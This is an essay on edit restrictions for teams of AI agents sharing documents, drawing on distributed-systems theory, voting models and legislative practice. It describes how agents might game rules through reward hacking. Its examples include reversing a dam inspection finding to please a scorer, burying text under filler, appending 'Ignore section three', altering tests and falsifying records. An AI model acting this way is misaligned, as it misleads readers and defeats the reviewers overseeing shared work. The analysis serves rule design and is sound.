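# Restricting how AI agents may edit each other's work

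## What it means to restrict how agents edit each other's work

Edit restrictions are rules about what one agent may do to a text, a program or a set of notes that other agents also work on. For example, a rule might let an agent add sentences but never delete any, or cap the number of words it can change at a time. The US House of Representatives has worked under an edit restriction since 1789, and Wikipedia's editors have their own. Designers of AI systems now have to decide whether to restrict edits whenever several agents share a file. They usually hope that restrictions will lead agents to destroy less of each other's work and find fewer ways to cheat. It is still unclear whether they do, because researchers have seldom tested them directly on teams of AI agents.

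### Models, agents and pipelines

A large language model is a neural network that can generate, analyse and transform language and code. GitHub's *Application card* for its coding agents describes such a model as "trained on a large body of text data". By itself, a model only outputs text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that carries out some of that output as actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step.

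Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how Claude edits a file. Claude first requests the file's contents, and the developer's application returns them. Claude then outputs a request that names the file, the exact string to replace and the new string, and the application makes the change. If the old string is missing from the file or appears more than once, the application should return an error and leave the file unchanged. Because the model cannot change the file directly, a designer can put a rule in the application that the model cannot get around by arguing.

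A text pipeline passes work from one agent to another. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a pipeline that is about as small as possible. An executor agent produces a solution. A reviewer reads the problem and the solution, without seeing the correct answer, and either accepts the solution or rejects it with a written critique. After a rejection, the executor receives its solution and the critique and revises once. An empty or unreadable review counts as acceptance.

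Larger pipelines split up the writing as well. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts literature reviews. One agent plans an outline, other agents write subsections of about 1,000 words in parallel, an editor smooths the assembled draft, and a reviewer can send a part back for up to three rounds. The editor may improve transitions and vocabulary but must not change the facts. This rule is already an edit restriction, but it is hard to enforce because a program that compares two versions of a sentence can detect a changed word but not whether the change altered a fact.

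Many pipelines also have a scorer, which is the test, model or person that determines an agent's reward or whether it succeeded. During training, the reward is a number, and the training process adjusts the model to raise it.

### Kinds of edit

An edit operator is a kind of change to a text: insert, delete, replace, move or rewrite. Insert and delete are the basic operators. Replacing words means deleting them and inserting others in the same place, and moving words means deleting them in one place and inserting them in another.

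An agent can deliver a change as a full rewrite or as a patch. In a full rewrite, the agent outputs the whole text again, including the parts it meant to leave alone, and any of those parts can change. A patch, such as Claude's string replacement, specifies a place and a change, and software copies everything else untouched. The difference matters more when several agents write to the same text at once. *Shared memory*, documentation from Letta, a company whose software gives agents lasting notes, rates insertion as safe in that situation. It rates replacement as mostly safe, because replacement fails if the target string has changed in the meantime, and full rewriting as unsafe, because the last agent to write erases whatever another agent wrote in between.

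A revert undoes someone's contribution by restoring an earlier version. Consolidation means merging, shortening or removing accumulated text to keep the work usable.

### The restrictions and who enforces them

Under an append-only rule, agents may add text but may not change or delete what is there. Software can verify this exactly by checking that the new version begins with the old text, unaltered. But under this rule the text can only grow. Letta's shared blocks have a character limit, and its advice for a full block includes archiving old content or having an agent summarise it periodically. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* likewise tells developers to condense or prune a store of notes before it fills up. A designer who adopts an append-only rule therefore still has to decide who may delete text.

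An edit limit caps how much one revision may change, usually in words, tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) or lines. Software can count these exactly once the designer defines a single change. For example, replacing one word with another could count as one change, or as two if the deletion and the insertion count separately. A cumulative limit caps how much the text may differ from a fixed original after any number of revisions. Without one, ten revisions of three words each can change thirty words. Checking this limit requires the same counting, plus a stored copy of the original that no agent can edit.

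None of these counts measures how much an edit changes the meaning. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. Changing that one character spoils the dish, while reordering the whole ingredient list does no harm.

A germaneness rule restricts the content of a change instead of its size, so a change must concern the same subject as the text it amends. The term comes from legislatures. The U.S. House bars amendments on a "subject different from that under consideration", and an amendment can be relevant and still break this rule, according to *House Practice*, a U.S. Government Publishing Office guide to the chamber's procedures. When a member tried to change "livestock" to "agricultural" in a bill on emergency loans for livestock producers, the chair ruled the amendment out because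 it widened the class of producers the bill covered. The chair does not consider a member's apparent motives when deciding whether an amendment is germane.

A string comparison could not determine whether an amendment is germane. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments on the House Floor* (2015) puts the published precedents on germaneness at almost 2,000 pages, which suggests how much judgment the rule requires. In an AI pipeline, the judge would be a person or another model, and an agent can try to mislead either to get its edit approved.

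A read-only rule lets an agent see part of the work but not change it. Designers can state the rule in the agent's instructions, which works only if the agent complies, or enforce it in software. For example, the file system in Anthropic's memory stores rejects any write to a read-only store.

Finally, a designer can let an agent propose changes without applying them. Programmers do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes that must be approved before they enter the shared code. *CoWriter* (2026) has a reviewing agent of this kind for prose. The agent reads the current document and the stated writing goal, then lists strengths, issues and suggested fixes, but does none of the writing.

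*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) reports a week-long study of 30 people in 14 teams whose AI agents could only leave comments. The agents were restricted this way partly because earlier research had found that co-writers read direct edits as criticism. People accepted 136 suggestions that agents made in reply to a person's comment. They accepted only 16 that agents initiated, although agents posted 376 comments while running tasks across the documents. Some users felt overwhelmed and ignored some of the comments. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model for 2026, so people might accept more suggestions from a stronger one. Still, the protection that this restriction offers depends on someone having time to read the suggestions.

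The reviewer may soon be another agent. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI reviewer can give approvals that count towards a project's requirements. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular file paths.

### The harms the rules are meant to prevent

The most obvious risk is lost work. Laban and colleagues had 19 models make 20 successive edits to documents from 52 professional fields, and even the three strongest models of spring 2026 corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The errors were sparse and came with no warning, and keeping old versions helps only if someone notices the damage.

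The second harm is endless reverting. Two agents with different aims can each keep restoring their own version, so the text makes no progress. Wikipedia editors call this an edit war, and both people and automated editors can get into one.

Reward hacking is scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists forms it takes in writing, including gaming a readability or word-count measure and flattering the grader. An agent with access to the tests that score it may alter them.

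A degenerate strategy is any behaviour that satisfies the rules or the scorer while making the shared work worse or useless. It can arise even without a scorer. For example, an agent under an append-only rule can bury a sentence it would otherwise delete under forty paragraphs of filler without breaking any rule.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and the remedy is to change what the agent is rewarded for. In the other, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, and the remedy is to close it. Edit restrictions can close loopholes, but they don't fix a flawed reward.

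### A worked example

Suppose a draft reads, "The dam is safe. Inspectors found two cracks." An editing agent revises it, and the scorer is a model that reads only the final text and rates how reassured a reader would feel, regardless of whether the text is true. In this example, additions under the append-only rule go at the end, and the three-word limit counts each deleted word and each inserted word.

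| Rule | Text after the agent's best move | What the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Free editing | The dam is safe. Inspectors found it in perfect condition. | Nothing; the cracks are gone |
| Append-only | The dam is safe. Inspectors found two cracks. Both are harmless. | The cracks stay on the page, next to a claim nobody checked |
| Three-word limit | The dam is safe. Inspectors found no cracks. | It blocked deleting the second sentence (four words) but not reversing it (two words) |
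| Germaneness | The dam is safe. Inspectors found it in perfect condition. | It kept out remarks about the lovely lake |

The three-word limit is the worst for the reader. Under free editing, the agent at least has to make a visible rewrite, but under the limit a tiny change reverses the finding, and a reviewer who skims small edits will probably miss it. A cumulative limit of three words wouldn't help either, because the lie takes only two. The germaneness rule fails because a false statement about the dam's condition is still germane.

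Append-only does best, because a careful reader can still find the mention of the cracks. But this protection fails if the agent may insert words anywhere, because it can then write "Inspectors found fewer than two cracks", which keeps every original word in its original order. The rule also restricts an honest agent. If the dam is unsafe, the agent cannot correct the first sentence and can only add a third one contradicting it.

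Making the second sentence read-only would protect the finding, but the agent would then edit the first to read "The dam is safe, and the next sentence is out of date." If the agent may only propose edits, the outcome depends on who approves them. A reviewer who has the inspection report will reject "no cracks", but one who sees only the finished text can't check the claim. Each restriction changes which texts the agent can produce, but the agent still looks for the most reassuring one.

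### Why parliaments and Wikipedia, and where the comparison is weak

Since few studies have directly tested teams of AI agents, much of the evidence comes from people. Legislatures have long amended shared texts under explicit rules and kept records of what happened. Wikipedia is especially useful because software already edits alongside people there. *Even good bots fight*, a study of how Wikipedia's bots interact, reports that bots made about 15% of all edits across its language editions in 2014. However, those bots were simple scripts for repetitive chores, very different from language models.

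People also differ from AI agents in ways that affect whether a rule works. A legislator who abuses the amendment process has to face the same colleagues next year. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) restates the standard game theory result that keeping records can sustain cooperation, because future partners can see bad behaviour and punish it. The same paper warns that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) adds that if an agent can easily replace its identity, a ruined reputation need not last, so the fear of ruining it may not restrain the agent.

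Gurney and Morstatter argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) that human institutions assume participants who each persist as one person and who learn skills instead of copying them. But a developer can copy an AI agent's skill without copying its account or history, and can create an agent that exists for a single task. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) suggests that agents may cooperate because they are largely duplicates of one another, even when repeated interaction would have little effect because the agents do not care about their successors' reputation. In an editing pipeline, this could help or hurt, since a reviewer that cooperates readily with the writer may also approve the writer's mistakes.

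People also tire, so most who try to get around a three-word limit by making repeated edits will give up. An agent needs only computation to submit a hundred small edits. Retraining makes this worse. If a developer trains an agent under a fixed rule with a flawed reward, the agent may try the rule's weak points thousands of times, and every later copy inherits whatever worked.

Software can apply an append-only rule or a word limit to every edit without exception, whereas the House rule depends on people to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Speaker usually takes no initiative, so a member has to raise a point of order, and the House can waive the rule altogether. Evidence about people is therefore most useful for understanding what a rule makes possible, such as which texts a series of permitted amendments can produce. It is less useful for predicting how often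 AI agents will exploit those possibilities, because how often people do so depends heavily on reputation and fatigue.

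## What append-only rules and edit limits guarantee in theory

Some effects of an edit restriction follow from the rule itself, whoever is editing. Under an append-only rule, agents can combine their additions in any order and end up with the same notes, though the notes keep growing. An edit limit makes the text change slowly. Both guarantees apply only to the wording, and agents still have a lot of room to change what it means.

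### Merging additions

Suppose ten agents each keep a copy of some shared notes, stored as an unordered collection of paragraphs. Each agent can add paragraphs without consulting the others, but none can remove any. Computer scientists call such a collection a grow-only set. To merge two copies, software takes their union, which contains every paragraph that appears in either copy. The order and grouping of merges don't affect the result, and merging the same copy twice changes nothing. Two agents that have received the same additions therefore hold the same notes, even if the network delayed, reordered or duplicated the messages.

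A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is any kind of data whose copies agree in this way without the machines having to consult each other. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) gives a general condition for this. Every update must move the data upwards in some fixed ordering or leave it where it was, and merging two copies must give the lowest state that is at least as high as both. For a grow-only set, "higher" means containing more, and merging gives the union, which is the smallest set that contains both copies. No machine has to wait for another, and the scheme works even if all but one of them crash. However, the proof assumes that machines fail only by crashing, and the scheme doesn't stop an agent from adding a falsehood that then spreads to every copy.

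An append-only scheme can still support deletion by recording it as another addition. Shapiro and colleagues describe a design that keeps two grow-only sets, one of added items and one of removed items, known as tombstones. Readers see the first set minus the second. Other designs let a removed item return, so the designer has to decide what happens when one agent adds an item while another removes it. In *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Almeida (2023) treats this built-in choice as the main advance over earlier methods, most of which could merge changes freely only if the order of the changes made no difference.

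If additions win over concurrent deletions, the merged text can contradict itself. Suppose one agent adds "The dam is safe" and then deletes "The dam is unsafe", while another adds "The dam is unsafe" and then deletes "The dam is safe". After the merge, every copy contains both sentences. Shapiro and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that merging can reach a state that no single sequence of the same edits would produce, since in any sequence one of the deletions comes last. The method guarantees only that the copies agree, and the same limit applies to the AI coding agents that researchers have since connected through such data types.

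Most documents also have an order, which a set lacks. If two agents add paragraphs A and B to the end of a file at the same moment, one copy can end with A then B and another with B then A. Both copies still begin with the old text, so both obey the append-only rule even though they differ. Sorting the paragraphs by timestamp makes the copies match, but a paragraph that arrives late may then be inserted into text that others have already read. If every addition must go at the end, something has to decide the order first. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains that no design avoids this, because either entry could come next and a log that has them in one order can't be extended to match a log that has them in the other. In practice, a single server can decide the order by accepting one write at a time.

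### Reading before all the additions have arrived

Agents also draw conclusions from shared notes, and a conclusion can be wrong even if the notes merge perfectly. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies which conclusions are safe to draw early. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) calls a program monotonic if extra input never removes any of its output (if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)). According to the theorem, a program spread over several machines can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means exchanging messages, beyond those that carry the data, to make sure that nothing is missing.

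Their two main examples look almost identical. In the first, machines search for deadlocks, where programs wait for each other in a circle. Once a machine has seen a complete circle, it can report it immediately, because no further information can make the circle disappear. In the second, machines look for stored objects that nothing refers to any more, to free the memory. A machine that knows of no reference to an object may just not have learned of one yet, so it has to check with all the others before deleting anything.

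The same difference arises when agents share inspection notes. An agent can conclude "someone has reported a crack" as soon as it reads one report, but it can't safely conclude "nobody has reported a crack" until it knows that every inspector has finished.

Tombstones cause this problem even for simple reads. *Keep CALM and CRDT On* (Laddad, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shopper who adds a potato and a Ferrari to an online cart, removes the Ferrari and checks out. If the checkout request reaches some server before the removal does, the shopper buys a Ferrari. All the servers will eventually agree that the cart held only a potato, but by then the order has gone through. A question such as "has this shopper taken more than 100 actions?" is safe, because the count of additions and removals can only rise.

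Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a fix for the shopping cart. The checkout request carries a list of all the shopper's earlier requests, and each server waits until it has processed them before checking out. This works because the shopper made all of those requests and knows what they were. When ten agents write the notes, none of them has the full list unless it asks the other nine.

The original proof covered only certain database queries. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proved a version for distributed computing more generally, and Hellerstein's 2026 paper extends the result to any function whose inputs and outputs have an order. Applying the result to prose still requires judging which conclusions later text could overturn, and in ordinary language later text could overturn most conclusions.

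### The cost of keeping everything

If 10 agents each add 150 words to their shared notes in each of 20 rounds, they produce 30,000 words. If every agent rereads all the notes at the start of each round, each one reads 285,000 words in total, and the ten together read 2.85 million, which is 95 times what they wrote. Doubling the number of rounds would double the length of the notes and roughly quadruple the amount of reading.

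Cleaning up old entries brings back the coordination that the append-only rule avoided. Shapiro and colleagues describe a method that discards an old entry only after every machine has received it. The machines don't need to vote, but one crashed machine stops the clean-up for all of them. An agent could also keep its filler in place by never confirming receipt. Hellerstein and Alvaro recommend doing such work in the background, where delays matter less.

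That method suits entries that are no longer in use, such as a deleted item and its tombstone. Consolidating text that is still in use is harder, because someone must judge which of the 30,000 words are redundant and must be allowed to delete other agents' work.

### Cancelling by reference

An agent under an append-only rule can still cancel a sentence by adding another one about it. Suppose an agent finds the notes "Inspectors found two cracks. The east gate is stuck." and adds, "The first sentence above refers to a different dam." The original words remain, but a reader who believes the addition no longer thinks that this dam has cracks.

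Lawyers call this a non-textual amendment. A new provision changes the effect of an old one without changing its wording, so a reader needs both to know the law. A textual amendment changes the old wording directly. In February 1981 Lord Renton, who had chaired a committee on the preparation of legislation, asked the British government to instruct its drafters to use textual amendment for statutes in force and recently consolidated ones. He thought there was "scarcely ever any occasion" for the non-textual method. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, the Lord Chancellor replied that textual amendment was already the prevailing practice, partly because of Renton's committee, but he declined to issue a formal instruction. British drafters had therefore largely stopped using non-textual amendment, which is the method an append-only rule requires agents to use.

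A sentence that cancels an earlier one works like a tombstone, but software can't reliably recognise it. A tombstone identifies the exact item it removes, so a program can hide that item from every reader. The sentence about a different dam could be worded in many ways, and it might sit 20,000 words after the text it cancels. An agent that reads only the beginning of the notes will act on the cracks, which it would have ignored if it had read to the end.

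Designers could require agents to flag corrections in a fixed format that names the paragraph being corrected, and have software show each correction beside that paragraph. This would help honest agents, but a dishonest one could leave out the flag. Readers would then have to notice the inspectors' original sentence themselves, as in the earlier dam example.

### Limits on each edit

To analyse edit limits, define the distance between two texts as the smallest number of word deletions and insertions that turns one into the other. Replacing a word then counts as two. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version to the third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third. Repeating the argument for k edits, each of size at most b, gives

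distance(original, final) ≤ k × b.

The total change reaches this maximum when no edit undoes another. Since nothing limits k, the rule doesn't limit the total change. Replacing every word of a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 deletions and 1,000 insertions. With a limit of 50 per edit, that requires at least 40 edits, which ten agents can make in four rounds.

A limit per edit therefore restricts how fast the text can change, and it is useful if someone checks the text often enough. In this example, a reviewer who compares the text with the last approved version after every five edits will never find a distance of more than 250. Without such checks, an agent can make a large change by splitting it into smaller edits.

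Splitting can hurt honest agents more than dishonest ones. Suppose an agent needs to rename a function that a program calls in 40 places. Including the definition, it has to replace 41 words, a distance of 82. Under a limit of 50, the first edit can't finish the renaming and will probably break the program, unless the agent finds a workaround such as temporarily keeping both names.

When each pass may replace up to a tenth of the text, how much of the original survives depends on where the edits fall. If each pass replaces a random tenth, each original word has a 90% chance of surviving one pass and a 0.9^10 chance, or about 35%, of surviving ten. After 20 passes, about 12% of the original remains. But if the agents replace a different tenth each time, nothing survives ten passes, and if they keep reworking the same tenth, 90% does. Language models don't choose which words to replace at random,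 so measurements of how documents decay matter more than this formula.

### Limits on total change

A cumulative limit B keeps every permitted version within distance B of the original, so by the triangle inequality, any two permitted versions are within 2B of each other. It does not end an edit war, because agents can still edit forever within these bounds, for example by switching one sentence back and forth.

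The limit also protects any errors in the original. If correcting a report would take 300 changes and B is 200, no series of permitted edits can fully correct it. The agents can fix part of the report, but they can tell the reader about the remaining errors only by cancelling by reference, with a short note that the rest is wrong.

When several agents share the allowance, the first to edit can use it up. Suppose one agent uses all 200 changes to polish the introduction. Another agent that wants to correct a figure in the conclusion must first undo some of those changes, so the limit encourages agents to revert each other's edits. Separate allowances for each agent or section would avoid this but require more bookkeeping.

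A designer can also let a reviewer approve the current text as the new original and restart the count. This makes room for large corrections, but after n approvals the text may be as far as nB from the first original. The cumulative limit then becomes a limit on changes between reviews, and how well it protects the text depends on the reviewer.

Neither kind of limit stops an agent from changing what a text means. In the earlier dam example, an agent limited to one word can still insert "not" into "The dam is safe". Combining a limit with an append-only rule doesn't help much. Under a three-word limit, an agent can append "Ignore section three", which follows both rules and cancels a section of any length.

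### Adding paragraphs and voting on them

Since counting words can't protect meaning, a designer may prefer to let agents judge each other's additions. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) models a group that writes this way. The document is an unordered set of paragraphs. Any agent can propose a paragraph, vote for or against existing ones, and later change or withdraw its votes, but no agent can edit another's paragraph. The record of proposals and votes only grows. The document itself can shrink, because a rule recalculates which paragraphs to include after every event.

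The goal is a document that satisfies its writers and eventually stops changing. An agent's satisfaction is the share of the paragraphs it voted on where the outcome matches its vote. To maximise the group's total satisfaction, a rule has to include each paragraph whose weighted approval exceeds its weighted disapproval and exclude each one where disapproval is greater. An agent that has voted on ten paragraphs has a weight of one tenth on each. If nine such agents approve a paragraph, their combined weight is 0.9, so a single opponent who has voted on nothing else outweighs them with 1.0. A strategic agent would therefore vote on very few paragraphs.

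Finanser and Talmon call a rule stable if, from any point, some series of further events would make the document permanent. No rule that maximises satisfaction is stable, because enough agents can always change their votes and reverse a decision. More broadly, they prove that no rule is stable if it depends only on current votes and can produce every possible document. The agents could withdraw all their votes, returning the system to its starting state, and then cast votes that lead to a different document. To make a document permanent, a rule that can produce every document must also take the document's history into account.

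One way to guarantee that a document settles is to stop counting votes after a set number of events. But if the cutoff is seven events, an agent can decide the whole text by acting seven times before anyone else acts. The paper calls such rules harsh.

Its smooth rules instead raise the bar gradually. If a fraction x of the votes on a paragraph are in favour, its score after t events is

x × e^(−αt(1−x)),

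where α controls how fast the bar rises, and the paragraph stays in while its score is at least 0.5. For example, a paragraph with three votes for and two against starts at 0.6. With α = 0.1, its score after 16 events is about 0.32, so it drops out. A paragraph that nobody opposes keeps a score of 1 forever.

Over a long session, this rule gives every agent a veto. If 19 of 20 agents approve a paragraph and α = 0.1, the single vote against removes it after about 130 events, much like the delete-only vetoes in some legislatures. An opponent can speed this up by repeatedly casting and withdrawing votes on something else, since each one counts as an event. A new paragraph that only its author has voted on scores 1 and enters the document immediately. To prevent this, the paper proposes a variant that ignores paragraphs with too few approvals.

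Finanser and Talmon also simulated 20 agents acting at random for 300 events. Rules based on current votes gave high satisfaction but an unstable document, and harsh rules did the opposite. Under smooth rules, the document became more stable as events accumulated, but satisfaction fell. In a more realistic version, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 or 40 citizens drafting a city's climate policy over 150 or 250 events. Each citizen was assigned an age, sex, level of education and attitude, ranging from active resistance to strong support. Larger groups were more satisfied but changed the document more often, and no rule did best on both satisfaction and stability.

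In one shorter run, with 20 agents and 50 events, a proposal needed 70% approval to enter the text. A proposal for community gardens passed with 12 votes to 5, and one for gardening workshops passed with only 3 votes to none. A proposal to keep current farming practices failed with 5 votes to 4.

These simulations provide little evidence about cheating, because the agents had no outside reward to pursue and GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026. The satisfaction score also measures only whether agents got the paragraphs they voted for. Since they vote on each paragraph separately, they could approve two that contradict each other, or one that refers to another and cancels it, and the score would not reflect the problem.

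## Models of amendment rules and the committee experiments that tested them

When members of a group vote on changes to a shared text, the final version can depend as much on which changes come up for a vote, and in what order, as on what the members want. Political scientists have studied this since the 1970s, using mathematical models of legislatures and experiments with small committees of paid volunteers. Most of the models reduce a text to a few numbers, such as one for each issue it settles. This leaves out almost everything about wording, but it lets researchers work out exactly which texts a majority can reach under a given amendment rule.

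### How majority votes can lead almost anywhere

Suppose three committee members are amending a town's spending plan, which sets how many millions go to roads and schools. A wants (1, 1), meaning one million for each. B wants (5, 2) and C wants (3, 6). Each member scores a plan by squaring the differences from their preferred roads and schools amounts and adding the two squares, and they prefer lower scores. The plan starts at (3, 2), and members may propose any amendment.

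| Plan | A's total | B's total | C's total | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 5 | 4 | 16 | (starting plan) |
| (2, 2.5) | 3.25 | 9.25 | 13.25 | A and C |
| (4, 4) | 18 | 5 | 5 | B and C |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 4 | 16 | A and B |

After three votes, each won two to one, the committee is back where it started. Political scientists call this a majority cycle. More voting won't settle the matter, because for every possible plan in this example there is another that two of the three members prefer.

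The votes can also leave everyone worse off. A and B prefer (4.5, 0) to (4, 4), so the third vote could instead have led to (4.5, 0), which gives schools no money. The totals for that plan are 13.25, 4.25 and 38.25, so all three members preferred the original.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that such examples are typical. With two or more issues and free amendment, some series of majority votes leads from any text to any other, unless the members' favourite points balance each other exactly. This proof covered members who judge texts by distance, as A, B and C do. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended it to almost any smooth preferences, as long as no two members' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey concluded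 that someone who chooses which amendments come up, and when, can generally steer a group to virtually any outcome, including one that every member likes less than an available alternative.

The theorem describes what is possible when members vote for the better of the two texts in front of them. C voted for (2, 2.5) to improve from 16 to 13.25, and two votes later could be stuck at 38.25. If C had foreseen this, C would have voted no and the first amendment would have failed. An agent that judges each proposed edit on its own merits, without knowing what edits will follow, behaves as the theorem assumes.

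Capping the size of each amendment slows the committee down, but every plan can still lose the next vote, because anyone in this example who prefers a distant plan also prefers a small step towards it. For instance, A and C would both vote to move from (3, 2) to (2.9, 2.05).

Moving the text far takes many votes, however. Feld, Grofman and Miller studied the limits on agenda control using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the members' favourite points on either side. For three members, it is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by their favourite points. No majority will approve a move that increases the text's distance from the circle's centre by more than the circle's diameter. In the spending example, the diameter is about 2.6, so moving the plan 100 units from the centre would take at least 39 votes. Moving towards the centre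 is much easier, so Feld and colleagues expected plausible agendas to end somewhere in the middle. A program could still propose the necessary edits in minutes, if the other agents kept voting without looking ahead.

### What committees did when they could amend freely

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott reported how people behave in this situation. Committees of five chose a point on a plane by majority vote. The experimenters paid each member according to how good the final point was for that member, and nobody could see anyone else's payoffs.

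Some of these committees had a core, a point that no majority would vote to replace. The core predicted their decisions better than any rival model from economics, sociology, political science or game theory that Fiorina and Plott tried. When there is no core, McKelvey's theorem implies that majority votes could lead a committee anywhere in the plane, but experiments have generally found that such committees' decisions are about as stable as those of committees with a core.

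It can also matter who decides when the meeting ends. Researchers later reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of favourite points with groups of five and varied how the meeting ended. Voting to adjourn and stopping after a fixed time produced similar results. When a chair decided, the outcomes were more favourable to the chair, and the voting could go on for more than three times as many rounds. An agent that decides when editing stops might gain similar power over the text.

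*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) gives weaker support for the core's influence. Its experiment reused two of the original sets of preferences but had committees make many decisions over time instead of one. Their decisions drifted away from the core as the experiment went on, and the absence of a core again made no noticeable difference. A group of agents that maintains a document for weeks is more like these committees than like strangers who meet once, so evidence from single meetings may overstate how strongly the core attracts a lasting group's decisions.

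*Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2014) explains why researchers use such artificial committees. Because the experimenter sets both the payoffs and the procedure, a difference between two groups of committees shows what the procedure caused. Comparing real parliaments shows only that certain rules and outcomes occur together. To run such an experiment, the researcher must also spell out what "majority rule" means, including who may propose, who may amend and how the meeting ends, questions that the designer of an editing pipeline also has to answer.

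Fixed payoffs also limit how far the results apply. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* separates making decisions, where members know what they want, from solving problems, where they have to find out. Editing a report usually involves both. An agent may propose a wording, read an objection and realise that the objection is correct. Members of these committees could not learn from an objection that they were wrong about their own payoffs.

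### Voting on one issue at a time

Every vote in the spending example changed both roads and schools. If each amendment could change only one of them, none of the three amendments in the table could come up for a vote, and a plan at (3, 2) would stay there. A would like to cut spending on roads, but B wants 5 and C wants exactly 3, so both vote no. B would like to raise it, but A and C vote no. B wants 2 for schools, so B votes with A against any increase and with C against any cut. The plan (3, 2) is the median of the three favourites on each issue.

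In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) used this idea to explain why legislatures reach decisions when, under McKelvey's theorem, they could go on voting forever. His model has committees that divide up the work, jurisdictions that assign subjects to committees, and an "amendment control rule" that limits how the full body may change a committee's proposal. Shepsle called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning that the rules keep the text stable and it might not be stable without them. A germaneness rule, such as the one in the US House, is an amendment control rule. Feld and Grofman describe requiring amendments to a committee's recommendation to be germane as roughly equivalent to deciding one issue at a time.

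The argument assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that what a member wants on one issue doesn't depend on what the group decides on another. This holds for A, B and C, who each have a favourite amount for roads whatever the group decides about schools, but it is often false for texts. Suppose a report gives lengths in feet in both its prose and its tables. Every agent would prefer metres throughout, and every agent thinks a mix of the two would be worst. If the prose and the tables count as separate issues, agents who judge each edit by its immediate result will reject converting either one, because that would mix the units, and the report will stay in feet. Agents who look ahead could pass the first change and trust each other to pass the second.

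Someone also has to decide what counts as an issue, and this choice can determine the outcome. Suppose the committee votes on total spending and on the gap between roads and schools, instead of on each budget separately. The members' favourite totals are 2, 7 and 9, so the median is 7. Their favourite gaps, roads minus schools, are 0, 3 and −3, so the median is 0. The stable plan moves from (3, 2) to (3.5, 3.5), which is better for C but worse for A and B. Feld and Grofman study the range of outcomes that different divisions into issues can produce, which they call the Schattschneider set.

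When agents share a codebase, whether they divide the work by file, feature or type of bug could change which version survives, even if every agent's preferences stay the same. An agent that can influence the division may therefore get the version it wants without breaking the rule.

### Trading votes and changing the rule

Members who can make deals don't have to treat each issue separately. In the spending example, A and C both prefer (2, 2.5) to (3, 2). The one-issue rule is supposed to keep that plan out by stopping them from proposing it as a single amendment, but they can reach it in two votes. C votes to cut roads from 3 to 2, which C dislikes, and in return A votes to raise schools from 2 to 2.5, which A dislikes. B loses both votes.

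The trade only works if the members trust each other. Once the cut to roads has passed, the plan is (2, 2), which A prefers to the agreed (2, 2.5). If A then votes against the increase for schools, C ends up with a total of 17, which is worse than the 16 that C started with. If they voted on schools first, A would have to rely on C to keep the deal. A rule that members vote on one issue at a time therefore does more to keep a text stable when members can't talk or can't trust each other's promises.

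McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook tested procedural rules of this kind on paid committees in 1984. Political scientists usually cite their experiment as evidence that members who can talk freely will make deals to get around the rules. Cutting off messages between AI agents would make honest cooperation harder, and agents who share a document could still leave each other comments in it. Copies of one model might also find it easier to trust each other to keep a deal.

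The political scientist William Riker raised a more basic objection in 1980. If a rule determines who wins, the losers have a reason to attack it. A and C could vote to suspend the one-issue rule, pass (2, 2.5) in a single amendment and then restore the rule. On this view, a structure-induced equilibrium lasts only while no majority sees what it would gain from a different structure. Legislatures are vulnerable because their members vote on their own procedures. Agents have no such vote when software enforces the rule, so to get around it they would have to persuade the developer, find a bug or change how the software classifies an edit.

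A rule about the order of votes can protect a text without dividing it into issues. Under a forward agenda, each successful amendment immediately becomes the new text, as in the table above. Under a backward agenda, the committee first votes on the amendments against each other, then on the winner against the original text. Because that last vote is final, members have no reason to vote against the version they prefer, so the result must be either the original or something that a majority likes better. If (3, 2) is the original, the committee can't end up with (4, 4) or (4.5, 0), whatever happens in the earlier votes, but it could still end up with (2, 2.5).

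Rick Wilson compared the two orders in committee experiments in 1986, but the backward agenda's guarantee follows from the last vote alone and does not depend on his results. A designer could apply this guarantee to AI agents by keeping the original draft and asking them to choose between that draft and the final version. This would catch a long series of edits that each looked like an improvement but together made the text worse in most agents' judgment. It would not catch an error that most agents approve of.

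### Dividing a fixed number of words

In another family of models, members compete for something limited. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models legislators who divide a fixed budget, each wanting as much as possible for their own district. Three agents would face the same problem if they shared a 900-word summary and each cared only about how many words its own findings got.

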